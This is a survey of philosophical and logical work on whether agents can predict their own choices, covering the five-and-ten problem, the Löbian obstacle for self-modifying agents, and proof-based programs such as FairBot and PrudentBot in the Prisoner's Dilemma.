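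Hájek finds this hard to believe and thinks that even the wine case counts against the thesis. The diner surely knows that she is more likely to order red than to order red and then port, and that both are more likely than drinking a glass of petrol. If she can make these comparisons, it is unclear why she can't assign a probability to each option.

### Bets on one's own choice

The main arguments for the strong thesis start from the usual way of measuring probabilities, which is by betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains. Someone who would either buy or sell it for 45 cents assigns rain a probability of 45%. The betting rate is the ratio of the ticket's price to its prize, and it should be the same whether the prize is large or small.

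Spohn argued that a person's bets on her own choice don't measure how probable she thinks that choice is. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white by 4 points, and someone offers her a ticket that costs 10 points and pays 15 if she orders white. She should buy it and order white, because the gain of 5 outweighs her preference. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, she should refuse it, because a gain of 2 does not. The ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both cases. Her decision depends only on the size of the gain, so she has no betting rate for white and, Spohn concludes, no probability for it either.

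Rabinowicz replies that buying the ticket is not the same as ordering white. The diner should buy it only if she is sure enough that she will then order white. If she is certain of this because she is certain that she always chooses the best option, she is already predicting her choice with certainty, which even the weak thesis forbids.

A defender can repair the argument by assuming only that the offer makes her more likely to order white. A bet cannot measure a probability that changes as soon as someone offers the bet. But the same is true of a bet on what she will order next week, and Levi accepts that she can predict that. The defender might imagine that she forgets next week's bet as soon as she makes it, so that it can't influence her, whereas she has no time to forget a bet on a choice she is making now. Rabinowicz accepts this version of the argument but not its conclusion. He agrees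 that the diner has no betting rate for her current options, but infers that a probability is not always a betting rate.

Hájek gives an independent reason for separating probabilities from betting rates. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it. His low betting rate would not mean that he had doubted he would fall asleep before the bet was offered. Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could measure the diner's probability. She agrees to a price for the ticket with no idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so the agreement gives her no motive to order either wine. If she judges such agreements by their worst case, she will accept only a price that matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever that uncertain about whether they will buy or sell.

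Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion about Frank Ramsey's theory, which defines degrees of belief by the bets a person would choose. A bet on the choice the person is currently making adds a reward for choosing one way, so it doesn't reveal what they expect to do. The strong thesis is true under Ramsey's definition of belief but can be false under another.

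Levi's version of the betting argument has a different conclusion, that the diner has no probability for ordering red. Suppose red is worth 10 to her and white is worth 6, and a ticket pays 5 if she orders red. If she buys the ticket for 5 and orders red, she ends up with 10, which is better than ordering white. So she should be willing to pay the full 5, which makes her betting rate for red 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will order red. Levi also holds that an act is not an option for an agent who is certain not to do it. White is then no longer an option, and the same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice. Principles of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out, and Levi denies that she has a probability for red in order to avoid this result.

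Rabinowicz objects that the diner may be willing to buy the ticket and order red, but not to buy the ticket if she might order white. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will order white, a ticket at full price has an expected loss of 0.5. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might stay in his lane. Professor Procrastinate is in the same position, because accepting and writing is his best option and accepting without writing may be his worst.

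Levi replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that this doubt has no place in the example. Buying the ticket and ordering red is one of the diner's options, and on his view, having an option means being sure of carrying it out if one chooses it. If she wonders whether she will really order red, she is treating her order as outside her control, so she is predicting and not deliberating. This answers Rabinowicz, but only by making the absence of doubt part of what "deliberating" means. Levi also concedes that it is not incoherent for the diner to have probabilities for her options, as long as she doesn't use them to calculate expected values, though he calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon".

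Hájek rejects other steps in Levi's argument. A rational person has no reason to be certain that they will choose rationally. Even someone who is certain of choosing the best option may not yet know which one it is, and they deliberate to find out. Certainty also doesn't remove an option in the ordinary sense, since the diner could drink the petrol even though she is certain that she won't.

### Whether the probabilities are useless

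After Levi's concession, much depends on whether the diner has any use for probabilities about her own order. Spohn thought she has none, because she orders whatever she likes best, however likely she was to order it. Rabinowicz replies that she need not give the probabilities up just because they are useless. If she had good evidence yesterday that she would order red, she still has it tonight. The probabilities can also save her effort, since she need not spend long considering a wine that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to order.

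Some decisions are hard to describe without giving the agent probabilities for its own choice. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city it predicted he would choose. The more he leans towards Damascus, the more he expects Death to be there, and the better Aleppo looks. Once he leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better. Rabinowicz explains this instability by the man's changing probabilities for his own choice.

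Hájek describes Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, which is based on such changes and so treats deliberation as largely self-prediction. An agent starts with some probability for each option, works out how good the options look given those probabilities, raises the probability of the better ones, and repeats. If the two cities are otherwise alike, the man's probabilities settle only at the fixed point of 50%, where neither city looks better.

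Levi would rather give up the theories that need these probabilities. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The player can also take an open box containing $1,000. Suppose the player knows how often people take one box when the predictor has predicted it. To work out from this how likely the million is if they take one box, the player needs a probability for the prediction, which also fixes a probability for their own choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, so it cannot be used to compare causal decision theory with its rivals. But the player may instead know directly how likely the million is given each choice, and Rabinowicz points out that an agent can have these conditional probabilities without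 having any for its own acts.

The loss to game theory is harder to assess. Players who know that they are all rational can often work out their own choices, which the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz thinks it is usually enough for each player to believe that the others are rational. He is less sure about correlated equilibrium, a solution in which players coordinate using signals. Robert Aumann's argument for it assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for everyone's actions, including their own.

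### Deciding as a way of knowing

Hájek raises two further difficulties for the strong thesis. Suppose on Monday the diner thinks she is 50% likely to order red on Friday. According to the thesis, she has no such probability once she picks up the menu on Friday, although she has learned nothing that counts against it. The thesis also makes her the only person at the table without an opinion about what she will order, which is odd because she knows more about her own leanings than anyone else does.

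*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) answers the point about vanishing probabilities with an example. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, which she is still thinking over. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident now, but she has no new figure yet. Any reasoner that takes time to update its beliefs will have gaps like this, including a diner who is updating her beliefs about what she will drink as she reads the menu.

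To explain why the diner lacks an opinion that her companion can have, Liu and Price use the philosopher Richard Moran's idea of transparency. Someone who wants to know whether they believe it is raining looks out of the window rather than studying their own mind. In the same way, a guest at a bed and breakfast who wants to know whether he will have toast considers whether to have it. If the owner asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it, the second question sounds to him like the first. He comes to know what he will do by deciding, while other people have to rely on evidence about what he usually orders.

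This defence supports a weaker claim than Spohn and Levi made. It rules out only a probability that the guest bases on evidence about himself while he is deciding. He may still remember yesterday's estimate, or carry a phone that predicts his breakfast orders, though Liu and Price would not count the phone as part of the agent who is responsible for the choice. They think much of the dispute is about words, because James Joyce counts half-formed intentions as beliefs and so holds that deliberating agents have probabilities for their acts. But Joyce also thinks that an agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, and that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a bad argument. Liu and Price take this to be the sound part of Levi's view. An agent could accept that part and still forecast its choice.

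Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, denies that an agent must set aside evidence about what it will choose. Suppose you are considering whether to adopt a child. Your best friend is certain that you will, and you trust your friend's judgement. You agree that you know you will, but you haven't yet seen the reasons in a way that settles the matter, so you haven't decided. You can work through them without suspending your confidence, and each step may strengthen it. Hieronymi thinks that deciding is pointless only when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of causing an illness whatever you do, there is nothing to decide, even though the outcome is uncertain. Deciding whether to adopt still has a point because the adoption, though certain, depends on your decision.

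If this is right, even the weak thesis is false. The example works because you have no reason to resist the prediction. A penalty taker does have a reason to resist if the goalkeeper hears her friend announce that she will shoot left.

Vavova argues in *Deliberation and prediction* that deliberation complicates prediction without ruling it out. Following Berislav Marušić, Vavova compares two people who are thinking of running a marathon. One has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The other always keeps his, but must win a place in a lottery that 30% of applicants win. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on each of them running. But Vavova argues that the first runner shouldn't treat her 30% as the second treats his, because whether she keeps training is up to her. She shouldn't ignore the figure either, because it can help her plan. Similarly, someone who knows how often smokers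 fail to quit will try to quit in a calmer month and ask friends for help.

Vavova suggests two ways to make this precise. The runner might be more confident of success than her record suggests, or she might accept the 30% but treat it as a weaker estimate than the lottery odds. The first would lead Professor Procrastinate to a bad decision. With the payoffs used earlier, he should accept the review only if he is more than 60% likely to write it. If his true chance is 30% and he raises his estimate to 65% because writing is up to him, he will accept, and seven times in ten the editor will get nothing. Most of what could go wrong for the runner also depends on choices she will make later, which Levi allowed an agent to forecast, so the example is better evidence about planning than about the strong thesis.

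### The five-and-ten problem

None of these arguments shows that predicting one's own choice does any harm, but a simple calculation suggests how it might. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the probability of each outcome given that action, which is usually defined as the probability that the action and outcome both occur divided by the probability of the action. If an agent is certain that it won't perform the action, this is 0 divided by 0, so the action's expected value is undefined. The problem is worse for a proof-based agent, because if it can prove that it will not take an action, it can also prove any statement about what happens if it does.

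Suppose a program must take either $5 or $10 and gets whatever it takes. It can read its own code and a description of the situation. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", then takes the 5 if x is larger than y and the 10 otherwise. In PA, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the program takes the 5, "if I take the 10, I get nothing" and "if I take the 10, I get a million" are both true.

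Let B be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The derivation needs the assumption that the program checks a list of candidate sentences in order, starting with B, and acts on the first one that is provable. For simplicity, suppose that an oracle tells it whether a sentence is provable.

1. Suppose that B is provable. The program finds this out before anything else, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5.
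2. It then gets 5, so the first half of B is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning from the program's code, so PA proves □B → B.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.
5. The program therefore finds that B is provable, and takes the 5.

Nothing proved in PA here is false, and anyone who follows the argument can correctly predict that the program takes the 5. The prediction is self-fulfilling. The program makes the wrong decision even though its self-prediction is correct and its reasoning is logically consistent.

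The result depends on the assumed search order. PA can also prove "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 10" directly from the payouts in the description of the situation. A program with that sentence at the top of its list would take the 10. The theorem therefore shows only that a proof-based agent can go wrong in this way.

Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a good decision theory needs a different kind of "if". If a deterministic program takes the 5, then its taking the 10 is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for 7 to be even. To compare its options properly, the program has to work out what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Philosophers call "if" statements with impossible conditions counterpossibles, and nobody has a generally accepted theory of them.

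### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that doesn't need such a theory. Before comparing any payoffs, the program searches PA's proofs in order for one showing that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. It compares payoffs only if no such proof exists. An oracle again has to tell it when that is so, because the search would otherwise never end. This is called playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

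If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the program won't take a particular action, so the program never takes an action because of such a proof. As with the contrary proof-based agent, if PA did prove this about some action, the program would take the first such action it found. PA could follow the search and prove that the program takes that action, which would be a contradiction.

The program can no longer find a proof of the false claim about the 10. PA proves from the description of the situation that if the program takes the 10, it gets 10. If PA also proved that if the program takes the 10, it gets 0, then PA would prove that the program does not take the 10, which it cannot do. The program can therefore find only the true payoffs, so it takes the 10, whatever the order of its list.

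*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies the rule to Newcomb's problem, using a program based on updateless decision theory (UDT). In UDT, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. The program's theory proves that taking one box gives $1,000,000 and that taking both gives $1,000, and it proves no other amounts, so the program takes one box. The argument assumes that the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, which is a stronger assumption than consistency.

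The rule gives a program roughly what the weak thesis requires of a person, because the program cannot rule out any of its actions by proof. The drawback is that PA cannot prove which action the program will take. With only two actions, a proof that it takes the 10 would also prove that it does not take the 5. An observer who uses PA+1 can still prove that it takes the 10, just as such an observer could predict the contrary agent. Levi's thesis is likewise about what the chooser can predict, whereas *Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers the claim that even somebody with full information about a free agent cannot always predict it. The program that plays chicken does not support that claim, since an observer can predict it perfectly as long as the program doesn't use the observer's theory.

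Playing chicken does not help in every situation. Suppose the $10 is genuine only if PA has no proof that the program will leave it, and is otherwise worthless. PA has no such proof, so the program would get $10 by taking it. Let Z be the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing", and suppose Z is provable. If the program takes the $10, it must have found a proof that it would not, so the money is worthless and Z is true. If the program takes the $5, Z is true because its "if" clause is false. So PA proves □Z → Z, and by Löb's theorem it proves Z. The program therefore treats the $10 as worthless and takes the $5. The chicken rule protects a program only when PA can prove the true payoffs from the description of the situation.

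A program can also avoid the original problem while still being able to predict its choice. A commenter on *A simple approach to 5-and-10* who helped to develop these programs recalls that the chicken rule became unnecessary once the group had reformulated UDT in provability logic, where a computer can decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. These programs look for the best outcome first. Suppose a program checks whether PA proves that taking the 10 gives 10, and considers worse outcomes only if it does not. PA does prove this, so the program takes the 10 at once. PA can verify these steps, so it also proves that the program takes the 10, without causing the original problem. In this problem, an agent can therefore reason soundly about the alternatives either by not knowing its own choice or by searching through the outcomes in a sensible order.

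### Trusting a successor without predicting it

An agent that wants to replace itself with a more capable version cannot rely on forecasts either. If it could work out everything the new version would do, it would hardly need the new version. It has to base its approval of the new version on a general property, such as never doing worse than a safe default.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester that tries to propose a better one. The agent doesn't trust the suggester, so it acts on a proposal only if the suggester proves that the proposal has at least as much expected utility as the fallback.

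Suppose the suggester now proposes that the agent rewrite itself as a successor with the same design and an equally good fallback, but a cleverer suggester. The agent might reason, "Whatever my successor sees, it will either take its fallback action or do something it has proved to be at least as good. Whatever it proves is true, so it will do at least as well as its fallback." The argument doesn't depend on a forecast of what the successor will do, and a human designer would accept the same argument as a reason to build the first agent.

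The agent cannot complete the argument if its successor uses the same formal theory. The step "whatever it proves is true" requires □P → P for every relevant sentence P, and by Löb's theorem a theory proves this only for sentences that it already proves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. The agent cannot avoid it by adopting a theory with an axiom stating that everything the theory itself proves is true, because such a theory would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares note that, with such a theory, Löb's theorem would let the agent prove in its safety check that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback.

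Fallenstein and Soares also show how too much trust leads to bad decisions, with an example that doesn't depend on the details of formal proof. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or leave it until the next day, when it will be in the same position. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that relies on a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, avoids this mistake. The Löbian obstacle keeps it from trusting its successor enough to justify waiting, so it presses the button today.

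There are partial ways around the obstacle. An agent can start with a strong theory and give its successor a slightly weaker one, which the stronger theory can prove trustworthy. If it starts seven levels up, it can rewrite itself only seven times. A more promising construction uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next trustworthy, so the rewriting can go on forever. These proofs cover only certain kinds of statement, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", which a computer could check for any given stretch of time. Fallenstein and Soares show that their agent's safety check can take this form if the agent gives less and less weight to rewards further in the future.

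More recent work replaces proofs with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Using probabilities does not prevent the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares report in almost the same form for a probabilistic system designed by Paul Christiano and colleagues. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent keeps them over time even though it could change them. They sketch some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

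*Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on this question, describes self-trust as the main thing an agent needs to avoid harmful changes to itself. The same mathematics might help explain when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and when an AI system would leave human decisions alone. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, where Demski is a mentor, the current project models human progress in science and philosophy as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other.

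These results may not remove the need for forecasts altogether. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines the 2025 results' assumption that an agent makes no error about which option its later self will judge best. If the agent's error is at most 2 points, it might still see up to 2 points of benefit in rewriting itself, and the same holds for errors of any other size. This temptation disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Levi would not object to this forecast, because it concerns a later choice and not the one the agent is making.

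## The view that proofs about one's own decision rule are enough

Playing chicken with the universe stops a program from proving which action it will take. By contrast, Peano Arithmetic (PA) can prove that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. This suggests that an agent doesn't need to start with a forecast of its own actions, because it can derive one if it knows its decision rule and can prove what follows from it. The main results are theorems about the logical self-consistency of programs playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also show which self-predictions a consistent program has to do without.

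### FairBot against itself

FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. So as long as PA proves only true sentences, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

When two FairBots play each other, each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and what the other does depends on its own search. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof in which the two FairBots may have different code. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first". The symbol ∧ means "and".

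1. The first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable. PA can verify this from their code, so PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Putting these together, PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of A ∧ B can easily be turned into a proof of A or a proof of B. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.
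6. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Only step 1 uses information about the FairBots, and that information is just two conditionals about their decision rules. Neither program has to assume that it will cooperate. That forecast first appears in step 5, as a conclusion. Self-AIXI, by contrast, must predict its later actions before it can choose its next one.

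The proof yields cooperation rather than defection because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Suppose a program has the opposite rule and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, it will defect against itself.

Tennenholtz's program, which compares the two texts, defects against a copy of itself with one extra space. FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different formal theories, as long as both contain a common theory strong enough for the proof above. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. These theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, so the FairBots still cooperate.

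### The defection that FairBot cannot predict

FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PA cannot prove that FairBot will defect.

1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates.
2. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates".
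3. So FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if PA is inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove either of them.

FairBot can therefore predict that it will cooperate with itself, even though this depends on two proof searches that each seem to need the other's result first. But it can't predict that it will defect against a program whose only instruction is to defect. FairBot cooperates when a proof exists, and PA can establish that a proof exists by producing it. To predict defection, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of some sentence. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, this would amount to proving its own consistency, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

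Here, an agent's self-consistency provably limits its self-prediction. If FairBot's theory is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot, but the theory cannot prove that it does. Having FairBot search for proofs in a stronger theory, such as PA+1, does not help, because its defection would then be equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove.

FairBot isn't directly harmed by being unable to predict that it will defect against DefectBot, since it defects anyway. This inability matters when another program's decision depends on proving what FairBot would do.

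### PrudentBot

PrudentBot is such a program. Barasz and colleagues designed it to correct what they regard as a fault in FairBot, its cooperation with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot gets 3 in that match but could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues give an example to answer readers who may think FairBot is right to cooperate in return. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. If this counts as the virus cooperating, the person is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks they should cooperate in return by spreading the virus.

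A program cannot solve this problem if its move depends only on how its opponent will play against it. Suppose program X's move depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's move against X, and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot must have found a proof that X cooperates, so PA can prove that FairBot cooperates with X. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since PA proves the same thing about both opponents' moves, X also cooperates with CooperateBot.

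PrudentBot therefore also considers how its opponent would treat a third program. It cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5. FairBot meets the second condition because its defection against DefectBot is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which is an axiom of PA+1. If the second condition used PA instead, FairBot would fail it. PrudentBot would fail it too, because its defection against DefectBot also depends on PA having no proof that DefectBot cooperates. With PA+1, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, by an argument like the one for two FairBots.

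The theories needed to prove these results follow a pattern. PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

| Match | Outcome | First theory that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | both cooperate | PA |
| FairBot and CooperateBot | both cooperate | PA |
| FairBot and DefectBot | both defect | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | both cooperate | PA |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | both cooperate | PA |
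| PrudentBot and DefectBot | both defect | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates | PA+2 |

PA proves all the cases of mutual cooperation in the table. Whenever FairBot or PrudentBot defects, it does so because some statement has no proof in a particular theory, and only a stronger theory can show that the proof doesn't exist. For example, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because PA+1 does not prove the false statement that CooperateBot defects. The absence of that proof is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, so it takes PA+2 to show that the proof doesn't exist.

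PrudentBot defects against any program whose defection against DefectBot cannot be proved in PA+1. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Like FairBot, this program cooperates with itself and is never exploited. But its defection against DefectBot is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove, so PrudentBot defects against it. The same thing happens to a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of the weaker PA, and it and PrudentBot defect against each other.

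Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot could use a theory much higher in the sequence for its second condition, which would let it cooperate with more programs at no extra risk. However high the theory, PrudentBot will still fail to cooperate with some variant of FairBot. No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program there is another that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

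### Searches with a limit

FairBot defects if no proof exists, but an ordinary program can't establish that none exists by searching, because the search would never end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study two programs that stop after checking every proof of up to k characters. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with this limit. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates otherwise.

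The limit on proof length can change what a program does. No proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters, so CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, but CupodBot with a limit of a billion characters finds a proof and defects.

If k is large enough, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot would do against itself, around 95% guessed that it would defect. A common reason was that a proof of cooperation would have to show that the program finds a proof, which would have to show that the program finds a proof, and so on, so it could never fit within a finite limit. Two copies of CupodBot, similarly, both defect if k is large enough, even though CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

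These results depend on a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches, which Critch (2016) proved. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself". Suppose the theory proves that, for every k above some threshold, p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then p[k] does have a proof of at most k characters for every k above a second threshold.

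DupocBot meets the assumption because, if there is a proof of at most k characters that DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself, the program will find it and cooperate. It follows that, for large k, this proof exists.

The proof can fit within the limit because it can rely on a single general proof, of fixed length, that covers every k above the threshold without going through the search step by step. Applying the general proof to a particular k mainly requires writing down k, which takes about log k characters. For example, if the general proof had 10,000 characters and applying it took a few hundred more, the whole proof would fit easily within a limit of 20,000.

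Critch and colleagues also show that the programs don't have to be deterministic. In one version, a program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. If q is 90% and the limit on the proof search is large enough, two copies of this program both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

### What it costs to prove that a search fails

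PA can prove that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot, which it could not prove for FairBot. Because the search is limited, the proof can check every string of up to k characters, as it could for the contrary agent. But the number of strings grows exponentially with k, so a proof that lists them all is far longer than k.

A shorter proof that a search fails may exist, but Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof cannot always fit within the search's own limit. Their example is the contrary agent with a limited search, which looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the theory proves only true sentences, the search fails and the agent defects. Any proof that it defects must be longer than k characters, because otherwise the agent would have found it and cooperated.

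Nobody knows how much longer these proofs have to be. The question is closely related to the length of the shortest proof that no contradiction can be derived from the theory in n characters or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of this shortest proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, such as the square root or the tenth root. It is not known whether about n characters are enough.

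Because of this gap, Duclaux and colleagues cannot settle the outcome of some simple matches. One of their programs defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays DupocBot, its search fails and it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove that this search will fail, which is harder than proving that DupocBot isn't CupodBot. If the proof fits within k characters, both programs cooperate, and if not, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

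The same uncertainty affects a version of PrudentBot that uses the limit k for both conditions. It cooperates with itself if short enough proofs of failure exist and defects otherwise. The original PrudentBot avoided the problem by using PA+1 for its second condition. A program with limited searches can only use a larger limit instead, which may have to be exponential in k if there are no shortcuts.

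### DupocBot against CupodBot

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot gives CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that, for large k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they meet. A symmetry argument almost proves this, but the proof system might not treat the two actions the same way. If it encodes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, proofs about one action might be slightly shorter than proofs about the other. One program's proof search could then succeed while the other's fails.

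Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 by constructing a proof system that is exactly symmetrical. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, along with an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The outcome then follows in four steps:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot will defect against it. Each of these statements becomes the other when the two actions are swapped, so one has a proof of at most k characters exactly if the other does.
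2. The two searches therefore both succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But then DupocBot would have found a proof of something false, which is impossible if the system proves only true sentences.
4. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k. With the payoffs used earlier, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program can prove its statement within its limit. An outside observer can predict the result in four steps by assuming in step 3 that the proof system proves only true sentences, which the system cannot in general prove about itself. The theorem is about the symmetrical system, so it may not hold if proofs about cooperation and proofs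 about defection have different lengths.

Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, called the kernel, verifies every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Because the kernel checks every proof, a theorem's correctness does not depend on who or what wrote its proof.

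The same project also found an error in the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues stated that a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise, would cooperate with CooperateBot. The program actually defects against any given opponent once its limit is large enough. If it can prove that it will defect, it can also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the "if" clause is false. So a proof that it defects makes it defect, and by the limited version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The program that took the 5 in the five-and-ten problem went wrong in the same way. This program also reasons consistently and predicts its own action correctly, but it can never get the 3 points for mutual cooperation.

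### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter proof of cooperation, which doesn't use Löb's theorem. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* presents the result, now called Payor's lemma, and applies it to groups of agents.

Let x be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x says that if the group can prove that it will cooperate, it will. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes a group with this property as trustworthy. The lemma says that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. In words, if the group will cooperate as long as it can prove that it is trustworthy, then it will cooperate. The proof has six steps:

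1. The theory proves x → (□x → x). If x is true, then any "if" statement that ends in x is true as well.
2. So the theory proves □x → □(□x → x). If x is provable, then by step 1 the longer statement is provable too.
3. By assumption, the theory proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. From steps 2 and 3, it proves □x → x. The group is trustworthy.
5. Since the theory has proved this, it also proves □(□x → x). The group can prove that it is trustworthy.
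6. From steps 3 and 5, it proves x. Everyone cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem needed three rules about provability and a sentence that refers to its own provability. Payor's proof needs neither that sentence nor the rule that whenever a sentence is provable, it is provable that it is provable. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic. In these logics □ obeys the other two rules but need not mean "provable". *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that the whole argument for group cooperation takes about 6 lines, or about 18 if Löb's theorem has to be proved first.

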